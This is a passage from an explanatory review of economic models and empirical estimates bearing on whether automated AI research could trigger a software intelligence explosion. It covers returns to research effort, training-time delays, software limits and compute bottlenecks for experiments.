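Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that researchers can check while people still do much of the work. Each link in a feedback loop has a strength, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply the strengths of the links around each loop, then add the products for all the loops. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1.

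They estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which gives their threshold of roughly 15% more research effort per point.

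The calculation assumes that a given gain in effective compute raises the score equally whether it comes from better algorithms or more chips. It also applies only to the loop's current strength, so a loop that is below the threshold today could still cross it later.

Cunningham and colleagues also show that AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness in the wider economy grows at an ordinary rate. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms. Broader abilities, such as those that matter for most jobs, might depend on data that AI companies can't easily get. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, particularly in areas like mathematics and software, where computers can check the results.

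### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Most of these models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of a model that can't do a task may be no more useful for it than one copy.

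Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires the returns to research to be above 1 for both, so the lower return determines whether progress accelerates.

If only efficiency improves, people's remaining tasks limit the research. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research capacity can't exceed

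human labour × (human-only share)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. If σ is 0, so that every task is indispensable in fixed proportion, Amdahl's law applies and capacity can rise at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold. Either way, progress eventually slows unless AI keeps taking over more tasks.

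If only capability improves, a company's AI can do a wider range of research tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency on fixed tasks (0.92 a year) by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies (0.86 a year). The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After attributing 46% of the horizon's growth to software, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

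This second estimate may be much too high. The inputs imply that the human-only share of the work should fall by about 65% in five months. In the Anthropic figures from Chan and colleagues, the share of research work that AI did not complete with only high-level supervision fell by about a quarter between March and August 2026. Putting that slower pace into Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1. The comparison is rough, since five months is a short period and people may not yet have handed over everything AI can do. More generally, task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because choosing a research direction can take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of coding.

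Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely published estimates vary. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

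The model changes the usual test for an explosion. A high r for efficiency is no longer enough, but full automation is no longer necessary if the human-only share shrinks quickly enough. Because the model leaves out experiment compute, it could make an explosion look too easy. And when AI becomes better than the best people at a task, the model counts this only as higher efficiency, so it may understate what AI with superhuman research judgement could do.

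### The time it takes to train new models

The formulas so far assume that AI researchers benefit from each software improvement immediately. In practice, they often have to wait for a new model.

Ord examines how such delays affect an explosion. His model divides the feedback loop into separate rounds, each lasting one generation time. AI's abilities can become infinite by some date only if they grow without limit from round to round and the generation times add up to a finite total.

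He illustrates this with an idea that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. The total is finite only because the generation times shrink fast enough. If they were one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they would still shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit, and AI's abilities would be finite on any given date.

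Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero, because some steps will always take a minimum amount of time. Growth to infinity is then impossible, however large r is, but progress can still accelerate. If we add a fixed training time to the earlier growth model, the dividing line for acceleration stays at r = 1. Above it, each generation eventually brings r times as many doublings as the one before. If r is 1.2, for example, a generation with five doublings would be followed by one with six and then one with about seven.

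This would require ever larger improvements from one model to the next. Ord finds it plausible that each new model would instead multiply AI's abilities by a constant factor. In that case, progress would accelerate while automation shortened the time between models, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. A long minimum training time could therefore end the acceleration early, even if research returns were high.

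Forethought gives several reasons why training might not hold back progress this much. Companies can improve models without training them from scratch, for example with better scaffolding or short fine-tuning runs. They could also use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run took two months, the company could repeat this indefinitely with three months of training in total.

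Those three months don't include the time needed to find each 30-fold improvement, and Ord expects training times to reach a floor eventually. Forethought argues, more modestly, that today's long training runs are partly a choice. A company loses little by training for three months when progress is slow, but it would have good reason to train for less time if its model would be out of date by the time it was finished. Nobody has direct evidence of how much companies could shorten the runs without giving up most of the gains.

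The time it takes to train new models is mainly a reason to doubt runaway acceleration. The large jump in research labour at full automation doesn't have to wait for a new training run, because it comes from running many copies of a model the company has already trained. If r is below 1, a constant training delay postpones the lasting speed-up but doesn't reduce it.

Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but the measure would never become infinite if the pattern continued. A few months of data also can't show whether the acceleration will last, because the returns could change later. The choice of measure matters too, since METR's time horizon could become infinite simply because AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test.

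### Limits to software

As software approaches the limit of what the same chips can do, r has to fall, and it eventually reaches zero because more research can't improve the software any further. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe any period of accelerating growth as part of an S-shaped curve.

How much this matters depends on how far away the limits are. Davidson estimates that they are about ten orders of magnitude away, which would allow about 33 doublings. Under the assumptions of the table at the start of this section, these would take about 2.7 years if r stayed at 1, and just over three months if it stayed at 2. In practice, r would fall along the way, which would slow the later doublings. Even so, most of a very large improvement could happen before the limits stopped progress.

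Forethought gives two reasons to think that the first fully automated AI researchers would be far from the limits. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so there is no reason to expect the maximum intelligence to be close to ours. The AI systems would also probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. But the brain's efficiency may depend on its physical structure, and software on ordinary chips might not match it.

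Ord adds that an explosion could end well before it reached the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm of any kind, and AI might lack the data to learn certain skills, however efficient its training became.

If r falls as researchers use up the easier improvements, an explosion is also more likely when full automation comes early, while r is still high.

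Limits also reduce the speed-up that occurs without a self-sustaining loop, but they do so later. On a fixed number of chips, progress stops accelerating as soon as r drops below 1, when software may still have much room to improve. The speed-up that relies on growing compute shrinks gradually as r falls further and disappears only when there is almost nothing left to improve.

### Tasks that stay with people

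Hard-to-automate tasks are a more immediate obstacle. They limit what extra AI labour can achieve, whether that labour comes from better software or more chips, so they limit the speed-up both with and without the feedback loop. In a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which Davidson and colleagues cite, such tasks make AI-driven growth trail off.

Forethought points out that automating some tasks would free people to spend all their time on the tasks still holding up the research. This helps only once, because after everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, further progress depends on automating those too.

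Davidson and colleagues reply that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. By Tadepalli's formula, each time cumulative research doubles, the share of tasks that only humans can do has to fall by more than half if every task is needed in fixed proportion, or by more than about 24% if σ is 0.61. The objection is therefore strongest if a few essential tasks can't be automated for years, and much weaker if the last tasks are automated at about the same rate as the earlier ones.

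Companies or governments may also choose to keep some tasks for people. Ord mentions meaningful human control and enforced pauses at certain levels of ability as possible restrictions. If people had to approve every new model before it could do research, the generation time could never be shorter than the review. A month-long review would make growth to infinity impossible and slow any acceleration, but AI systems already doing research could keep speeding it up during the review.

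## What past research shows about diminishing returns

Researchers have already made some of the easy gains in AI. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Nobody has yet measured the returns to research effort, r, in fully automated research, so the evidence comes from fields where people did the research.

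### Estimating r from growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Extra computing time improves its play by a known amount, so the researchers could convert each update into an equivalent saving in compute. By this measure, efficiency grew by 55% a year. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, which grew by 23% a year. Dividing 55 by 23 gives an r of 2.4.

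A fuller analysis put r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, only a third of the simple estimate. Dividing the growth rates attributes all progress to growing effort, but a field also improves while its effort stays constant. If the number of tests hadn't grown at all, the simple method would have given an infinite r. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the whole growth model to about 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, estimating r from how the pace of progress changed as testing increased and the program got better.

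For four other fields, the researchers had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. To estimate r, they started from deliberately vague assumptions, which gave it a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37.5, and then updated them using each field's single data point.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | r from dividing growth rates | Best estimate of r | 90% range |
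|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (2013–2024) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition (2012–2022) | doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (2015–2019) | doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-problem solvers (1997–2018) | doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (1998–2018) | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

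Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error. Logic solvers search for a way to satisfy many conditions at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

A field can have a high r and still improve slowly. Linear programming took about eight times as long as image recognition to double its efficiency, but its r was still near 1 because its research workforce also grew very slowly.

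The highest estimate, 3.5 for logic solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the most weight on chess because its data are the best. However, the chess figure counts tests, which are experiments, so it may be closer to the returns to all research inputs than to labour alone.

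All of these estimates are far above those for the economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort in the United States grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, which gives an r of about 0.27. But those 66 years of data provided no statistically significant evidence that more research raised productivity. The two rose together so closely that the data contained about as much information on their separate effects as three independent observations would. The effect of research was statistically significant in the chess data. The other four fields each have only one data point, which isn't enough to test whether the model is right.

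### Estimates for language models

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the single-data-point method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, at 1.9, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.2.

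Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, which shows how much the estimate depends on experiment compute. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 per year, compute at 1.3 and the efficiency of language models at 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 would give an r of about 1.3, but this attributes all of the efficiency gains to staff, including those that came from the extra compute.

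To divide the credit, they looked at OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After some adjustments, they gave compute a share of two thirds and labour a share of one third. The calculation then has three steps:

- Total research effort grew at (1/3 × 0.85) + (2/3 × 1.3) = 1.15 a year.
- The returns to all inputs, R, are 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96.
- The returns to labour alone, r, are a third of that, or 0.32.

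The same company's data imply that r is either above 1 or far below it, depending on how much of the progress came from compute. Ho and Whitfill note that the estimates based on papers would also fall below 1 if they were cut to a third of their value. The figure of 1.9 for language models would become about 0.6.

Greenblatt reads similar evidence more favourably. He estimates that language model software improved 3.5-fold a year while compute grew fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold, and he gives labour a share of 0.6. These inputs give an r of 0.90 in the same formula. The table shows how much each disagreement matters.

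| Inputs | Labour share | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI | 1/3 | 0.32 |
| The same figures with Greenblatt's labour share | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| The same again, but with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Greenblatt's figures | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Greenblatt's figures, if doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of labour | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Changing the labour share alone doubles r. The last row uses Greenblatt's revised view of how much training efficiency is worth, which doubles r again. Given this uncertainty, he put the chance that software alone could drive an explosion at roughly 50%, where an explosion means a gain in effective compute of more than 500-fold beyond the existing trend.

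The third row uses the recent doubling time that Chan and colleagues cite, which is shorter than the one Ho and Whitfill used. But AI systems now do part of the research, so counting staff in recent data understates how fast research labour has grown, which makes the estimate of r too high.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that R is about 1 relies on similarly rough inputs. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of its co-authors call the paper's numerical estimates "very loose" and say AI companies could publish more of the data needed to improve them.

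### Adjusting the estimates for an automated company

Image-recognition research improved training efficiency while chips became more plentiful. A software explosion would have to get more research labour from a fixed number of chips, so the historical figures need adjusting.

Forethought's August 2025 study, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the image-recognition estimate and adjusts it one difference at a time.

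| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training run also improve AI | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get a new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r because Davidson and Houlden think a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour. The second adds improvements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, which the image-recognition data don't include.

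The downward adjustment for experiment compute is fairly small. The argument for this is that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies haven't been able to run more of these experiments as compute grew, because the training runs grew too.

The adjustment for hardware scale is larger. Bigger computers let researchers look for algorithms that nobody could have used before, so some easy gains become available again. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months, but it measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which largely removes this effect. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16.

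For the last adjustment, they assume that r falls steadily to zero over the ten orders of magnitude of progress that they think remain before software reaches its limits. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would lower r from 1.7 to about 1.2. They think r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

The median is above 1 only with both upward adjustments. It would be about 0.6 without the first and about 0.8 without the second. The compute adjustment matters just as much. If it cut r by two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's labour share implies, instead of by a quarter, the median would be about 0.5.

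This range overlaps a lot with the 0.5 to 2 in Eth and Davidson's earlier Forethought study, but the overlap isn't independent confirmation because both rely heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates.

### Who counts as a researcher

Counting a field's papers or their authors can miss research that contributed to its progress, because some of that research happens in other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, and this idea owes much to image-recognition research. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who worked on this idea, but adding everyone in image recognition would include many whose work had nothing to do with language models.

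A company's staff list also leaves out relevant research, since OpenAI, for example, uses ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. The number of people in a new field can also grow very quickly from a small base, so counting only that field can make r look too low.

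Erdil and colleagues point out that workforces grow partly in response to progress, because people may join a field that looks promising. They couldn't find anything that changed the amount of research on the chess engine Stockfish without also affecting its prospects, so even their best estimate may mix up cause and effect.

### Biased measures of software progress

The estimate of r is proportional to the estimated growth rate of software, so if researchers overstate software progress by a factor of two, their estimate of r will also be twice as high as it should be.

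Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines Epoch AI's estimate that language models' efficiency doubled every eight months. The estimate comes from fitting a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data and release year. The formula effectively assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year.

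Some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. The formula understates software progress if developers with better algorithms also train on more data, because it attributes some of the algorithms' gains to the data. It overstates progress if better algorithms let a developer compete with less data.

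Whitfill finds some evidence that the rate of software progress has been overstated. The exponent that measures how much additional data helps was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to historical models. Because the calculation divides by this exponent, software progress could look roughly nine times as fast as it was. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the original researchers attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. Neither explanation is sufficient, given that a ninefold error would push nearly every estimate in this section far below 1.

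Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate of algorithmic improvement was 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when the quality of algorithms had a moderate positive correlation with the amount of data, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the bias could be large in either direction. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

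### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much the transformer's gains depend on scale by comparing it with the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers estimated the gap at about 77 times for the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017.

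The transformer's advantage thus grew nearly fourfold between the two accuracy levels without anyone improving its design. If researchers estimate software progress by tracking developers as they use more compute, they count the larger advantage as a software gain and overestimate r for a company with a fixed number of chips.

However, some improvements help about as much at small scales as at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between an early transformer and a modern one stayed about the same at different scales, as did the gap between two widely used training algorithms. So the bias may come mainly from a few large design changes and matter less during periods of gradual refinement. An automated company would also have enough compute already to get large gains from the transformer, but it would miss out on future designs that become useful only at scales it couldn't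 reach.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson reports that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Epoch AI had already noted that hardware and software had improved at similarly fast rates, as we would expect if software progress depended on hardware. The pattern doesn't prove that dependence, because companies might have increased spending on both.

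Other factors could make r higher than the estimates suggest. Most estimates leave out gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding, and Chan and colleagues add that researchers might need fewer large experiments if they learned to predict the results better from small ones. These factors could offset some of the downward corrections, but nobody has measured them well enough to say how much.

### What the range of r implies

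If r is 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, the feedback loop multiplies software's long-run growth rate by about 1.7, as long as compute keeps growing. Most of the speed-up from automation would then have to come from the larger and faster-growing workforce.

Small differences in r have large effects when r is near 1. The chess estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The feedback loop multiplies growth by about 3 if r is one standard error below that estimate, and by about 40 if r is one standard error above it. Even the best historical data is therefore too imprecise to show whether the speed-up would be moderate or would soon run into the limits of software.

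If r is above 1, software progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, but perhaps only slowly. When Davidson and Houlden account for duplicated work and limited compute, an r of 1.2 means each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before. They expect the acceleration to end after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. In their median case, most of the speed-up comes from the sudden jump in research labour at full automation.

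Chan and colleagues get a faster result by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields and ignoring limits on compute. In their model, r is about 1.4 and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. This is partly because they use a λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months.

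If labour accounts for only a third of past progress, r falls to about 0.46. Progress then slows from the start, with each doubling taking about 31% longer than the last. For these estimates to imply acceleration, labour's share would have to exceed about 0.72, which is higher than either the OpenAI budget or Greenblatt's guess suggests.

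## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

The calculations so far assume that extra research labour can always partly make up for scarce experiment compute, which critics of the explosion argument often reject. Testing ideas takes chips, and adding researchers doesn't give a company more of them. A bigger team can plan its experiments better and waste less computing time, but only up to a point. After that, each improvement takes more experiments than the last as ideas get harder to find, so progress on a fixed number of chips slows down.

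Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calls limited computing power for experiments the best objection to such an explosion. If the objection is right, limited computing power would also restrict what a company gains from the sudden jump in research labour at full automation.

### A cap on research effort

Economists express the objection with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

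Y = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and C is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. Y is the research effort they produce, and α is labour's share today. The new parameter, ρ, measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the function becomes the formula used so far, L^α × C^(1 − α).

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort can never exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × C. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ), so effort is capped whenever σ is below 1. The table shows how much research effort rises when compute stays fixed and α is 0.5.

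| ρ | σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37x | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40x | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |

Doubling the labour has nearly the same effect in every row, so METR's finding of no clear compute bottleneck at Anthropic so far is weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase in labour would do.

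The cap also depends heavily on the labour share. If ρ is −0.2, a labour share of one third, as in OpenAI's 2024 budget, lowers the cap from 32 to about 8. Greenblatt's share of 0.6 raises it to about 98.

### The cap with and without the feedback loop

The cap applies to extra labour from any source. Research effort can't rise above it, even if a company suddenly gains millions of automated researchers and software makes each of them more productive. With a fixed number of chips, the feedback loop therefore can't keep accelerating progress unless ideas become easier to find.

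But the cap is a multiple of experiment compute, so it doubles whenever compute doubles. In the earlier example, r is 0.6 and compute grows about fourfold a year. If the company gets unlimited AI labour on the first day, ρ is −0.2, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, software progress is at first 32 times its old pace, and twice its old pace after a year. It eventually settles at 1.6 times the old pace, because research effort can then grow only as fast as compute. Without a cap, the lasting speed-up was 3.9 times.

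Even so, the first year would produce roughly 4.6 years' worth of progress at the old pace. With ρ at −1, the most severe case in the table, it would still produce roughly 1.8 years' worth. So a compute shortage could prevent an explosion and most of the lasting speed-up but still leave a large one-time gain.

How fast the cap rises depends on the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as of November 2026, compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If experiment compute grew at the first rate and AI labour at the second, the ratio of labour to experiment compute would rise about 1.8-fold each year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That growth may not last, because the top companies' compute has been growing faster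 than the world's total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that these companies could be using a much larger share of that stock within a few years. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as chip production.

### How low the cap might be

Most estimates of ρ come from other parts of the economy. Davidson says they range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research effort at between 2 and 100 times today's level. When researchers at Epoch AI raised the objection, they used an estimate for American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of about 6 times today's level.

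Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI research. The data usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. Estimates over longer periods also put ρ closer to 0, perhaps because businesses gradually adapt how they work to the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could adapt in days or weeks, although working out how to reorganise the research might require experiments.

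Factories also get more labour mainly by adding workers, while automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where everyone was as good as its median researcher with one where everyone was as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second company would progress six times as fast. A speed-up that large would be impossible if the cap were below six, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

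Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on his judgement of what a company could do with abundant labour, and a sceptic could disagree. He adds that compute would make little difference within this range until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it would matter sooner. After a thousandfold increase in labour, research effort is 32 times today's level if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

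### An estimate from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of σ for AI research. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the previous decade. A company that spends its money well should then use more compute per researcher, and the size of the increase shows how easily compute can replace labour. If σ is 2, for example, compute per researcher rises by 2% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

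The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The first treats all research compute as interchangeable. The second counts how many experiments the company could run with its compute if each were close in size to its largest models. The table gives their main results and some of the checks they ran.

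| Data | σ for total compute | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

If σ is 2.58, labour can replace compute so easily that compute doesn't cap the speed-up. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without a matching increase in experiments.

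The answers differ because the largest models grew much faster than chips got cheaper. Suppose that computation becomes ten times cheaper while a company's largest model uses a thousand times as much of it. An experiment that uses 1% as much computation as that model then costs a hundred times more than before. In the first version, companies bought more computation as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. In the second, they kept paying for experiments scaled to their largest models even though the price of those experiments rose faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

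Whitfill and Wu also work out when a software explosion is possible. If σ is below 1, one is possible only if ideas get easier to find, and in that case even a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause it. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is above 1, only R, the returns to all research inputs together, must exceed 1, because labour can eventually take over from experiments.

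Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it changes when they control for the size of the largest models, which it should not. It also drops below 1 when they calculate compute prices differently. A σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10 leaves it unclear whether there is a cap.

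Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that these limited data are evidence against a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also conclude that nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson expects AI researchers to learn from ever smaller experiments. People already use small models to predict how large ones will perform. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model became as informative as full-sized ones, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Any such gain raises the cap in the formula proportionally, so a tenfold gain would raise a cap of 32 to 320. A one-time gain still leaves a cap, so to keep the loop going, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller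 experiments.

The history of the transformer partly supports this reply. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale but was already large at small scale, so researchers running only small tests would have picked the transformer but underestimated its advantage. With such tests, they could still miss an idea that helps only in very large models.

AI could also choose experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by its models. The Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, better choices can only save the compute used on failed experiments. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, avoiding all the failures would yield twenty times as many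 improvements from the same compute. To gain more than that, AI would need better ideas to test.

Davidson's third reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Experiments and AI labour therefore grow together as software improves, so there is no fixed cap on the speed-up, whatever the value of ρ.

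But this wouldn't make the loop stronger than in the simpler model. Better software must also have reduced the computing power that past experiments needed, so past research effort grew faster than the number of chips, and the returns to that effort were lower than an estimate based on chips alone would suggest. In the running example, this correction lowers R from 1.2 to 0.75, and the lasting speed-up is again 3.9.

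Whitfill and Wu point out that the third reply fails if experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training run by the same factor. If the company uses the savings to make its best model more capable, it can't run any more frontier-sized experiments than before. It could instead keep its models at the same level of ability for a while and use the savings to run more experiments, but its automated researchers would then grow in number without becoming more capable.

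Forethought answers that frontier-sized experiments can't be that important. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because progress should have slowed in that case no matter how many researchers joined the field. It is weaker evidence against a milder compute shortage, because the growing number of researchers may have made up for having fewer experiments, and the leading companies' own compute has grown faster than the world's.

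Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, also need few large experiments. Davidson argues that a company only needs one good route to better AI, so it can choose whichever depends least on compute. That works as long as the chosen route has room for improvement. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, and overall he puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%.

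### How much compute research uses now

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their compute budgets for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for the OLMo 3 models.

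The Chinese companies can learn from the leaders which ideas work, but Epoch AI notes that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. So even researchers who know roughly what to build may need a lot of compute to get it working, which makes it less likely that better choices could replace most experiments.

But companies set these budgets while skilled researchers were scarce and expensive. The budgets show that experiments are worth paying for today, though a company with almost unlimited AI labour might manage with far fewer. Some of the money is also wasted, because chips sit idle between experiments or while somebody fixes a failed run. Automated engineers could reduce that waste without any new ideas about how to train models.

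Denain and Wu's figures are also hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research took a third as much compute as training. The figures imply that OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. The sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates of σ if it was wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody has published the data to check.

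### A company with less time

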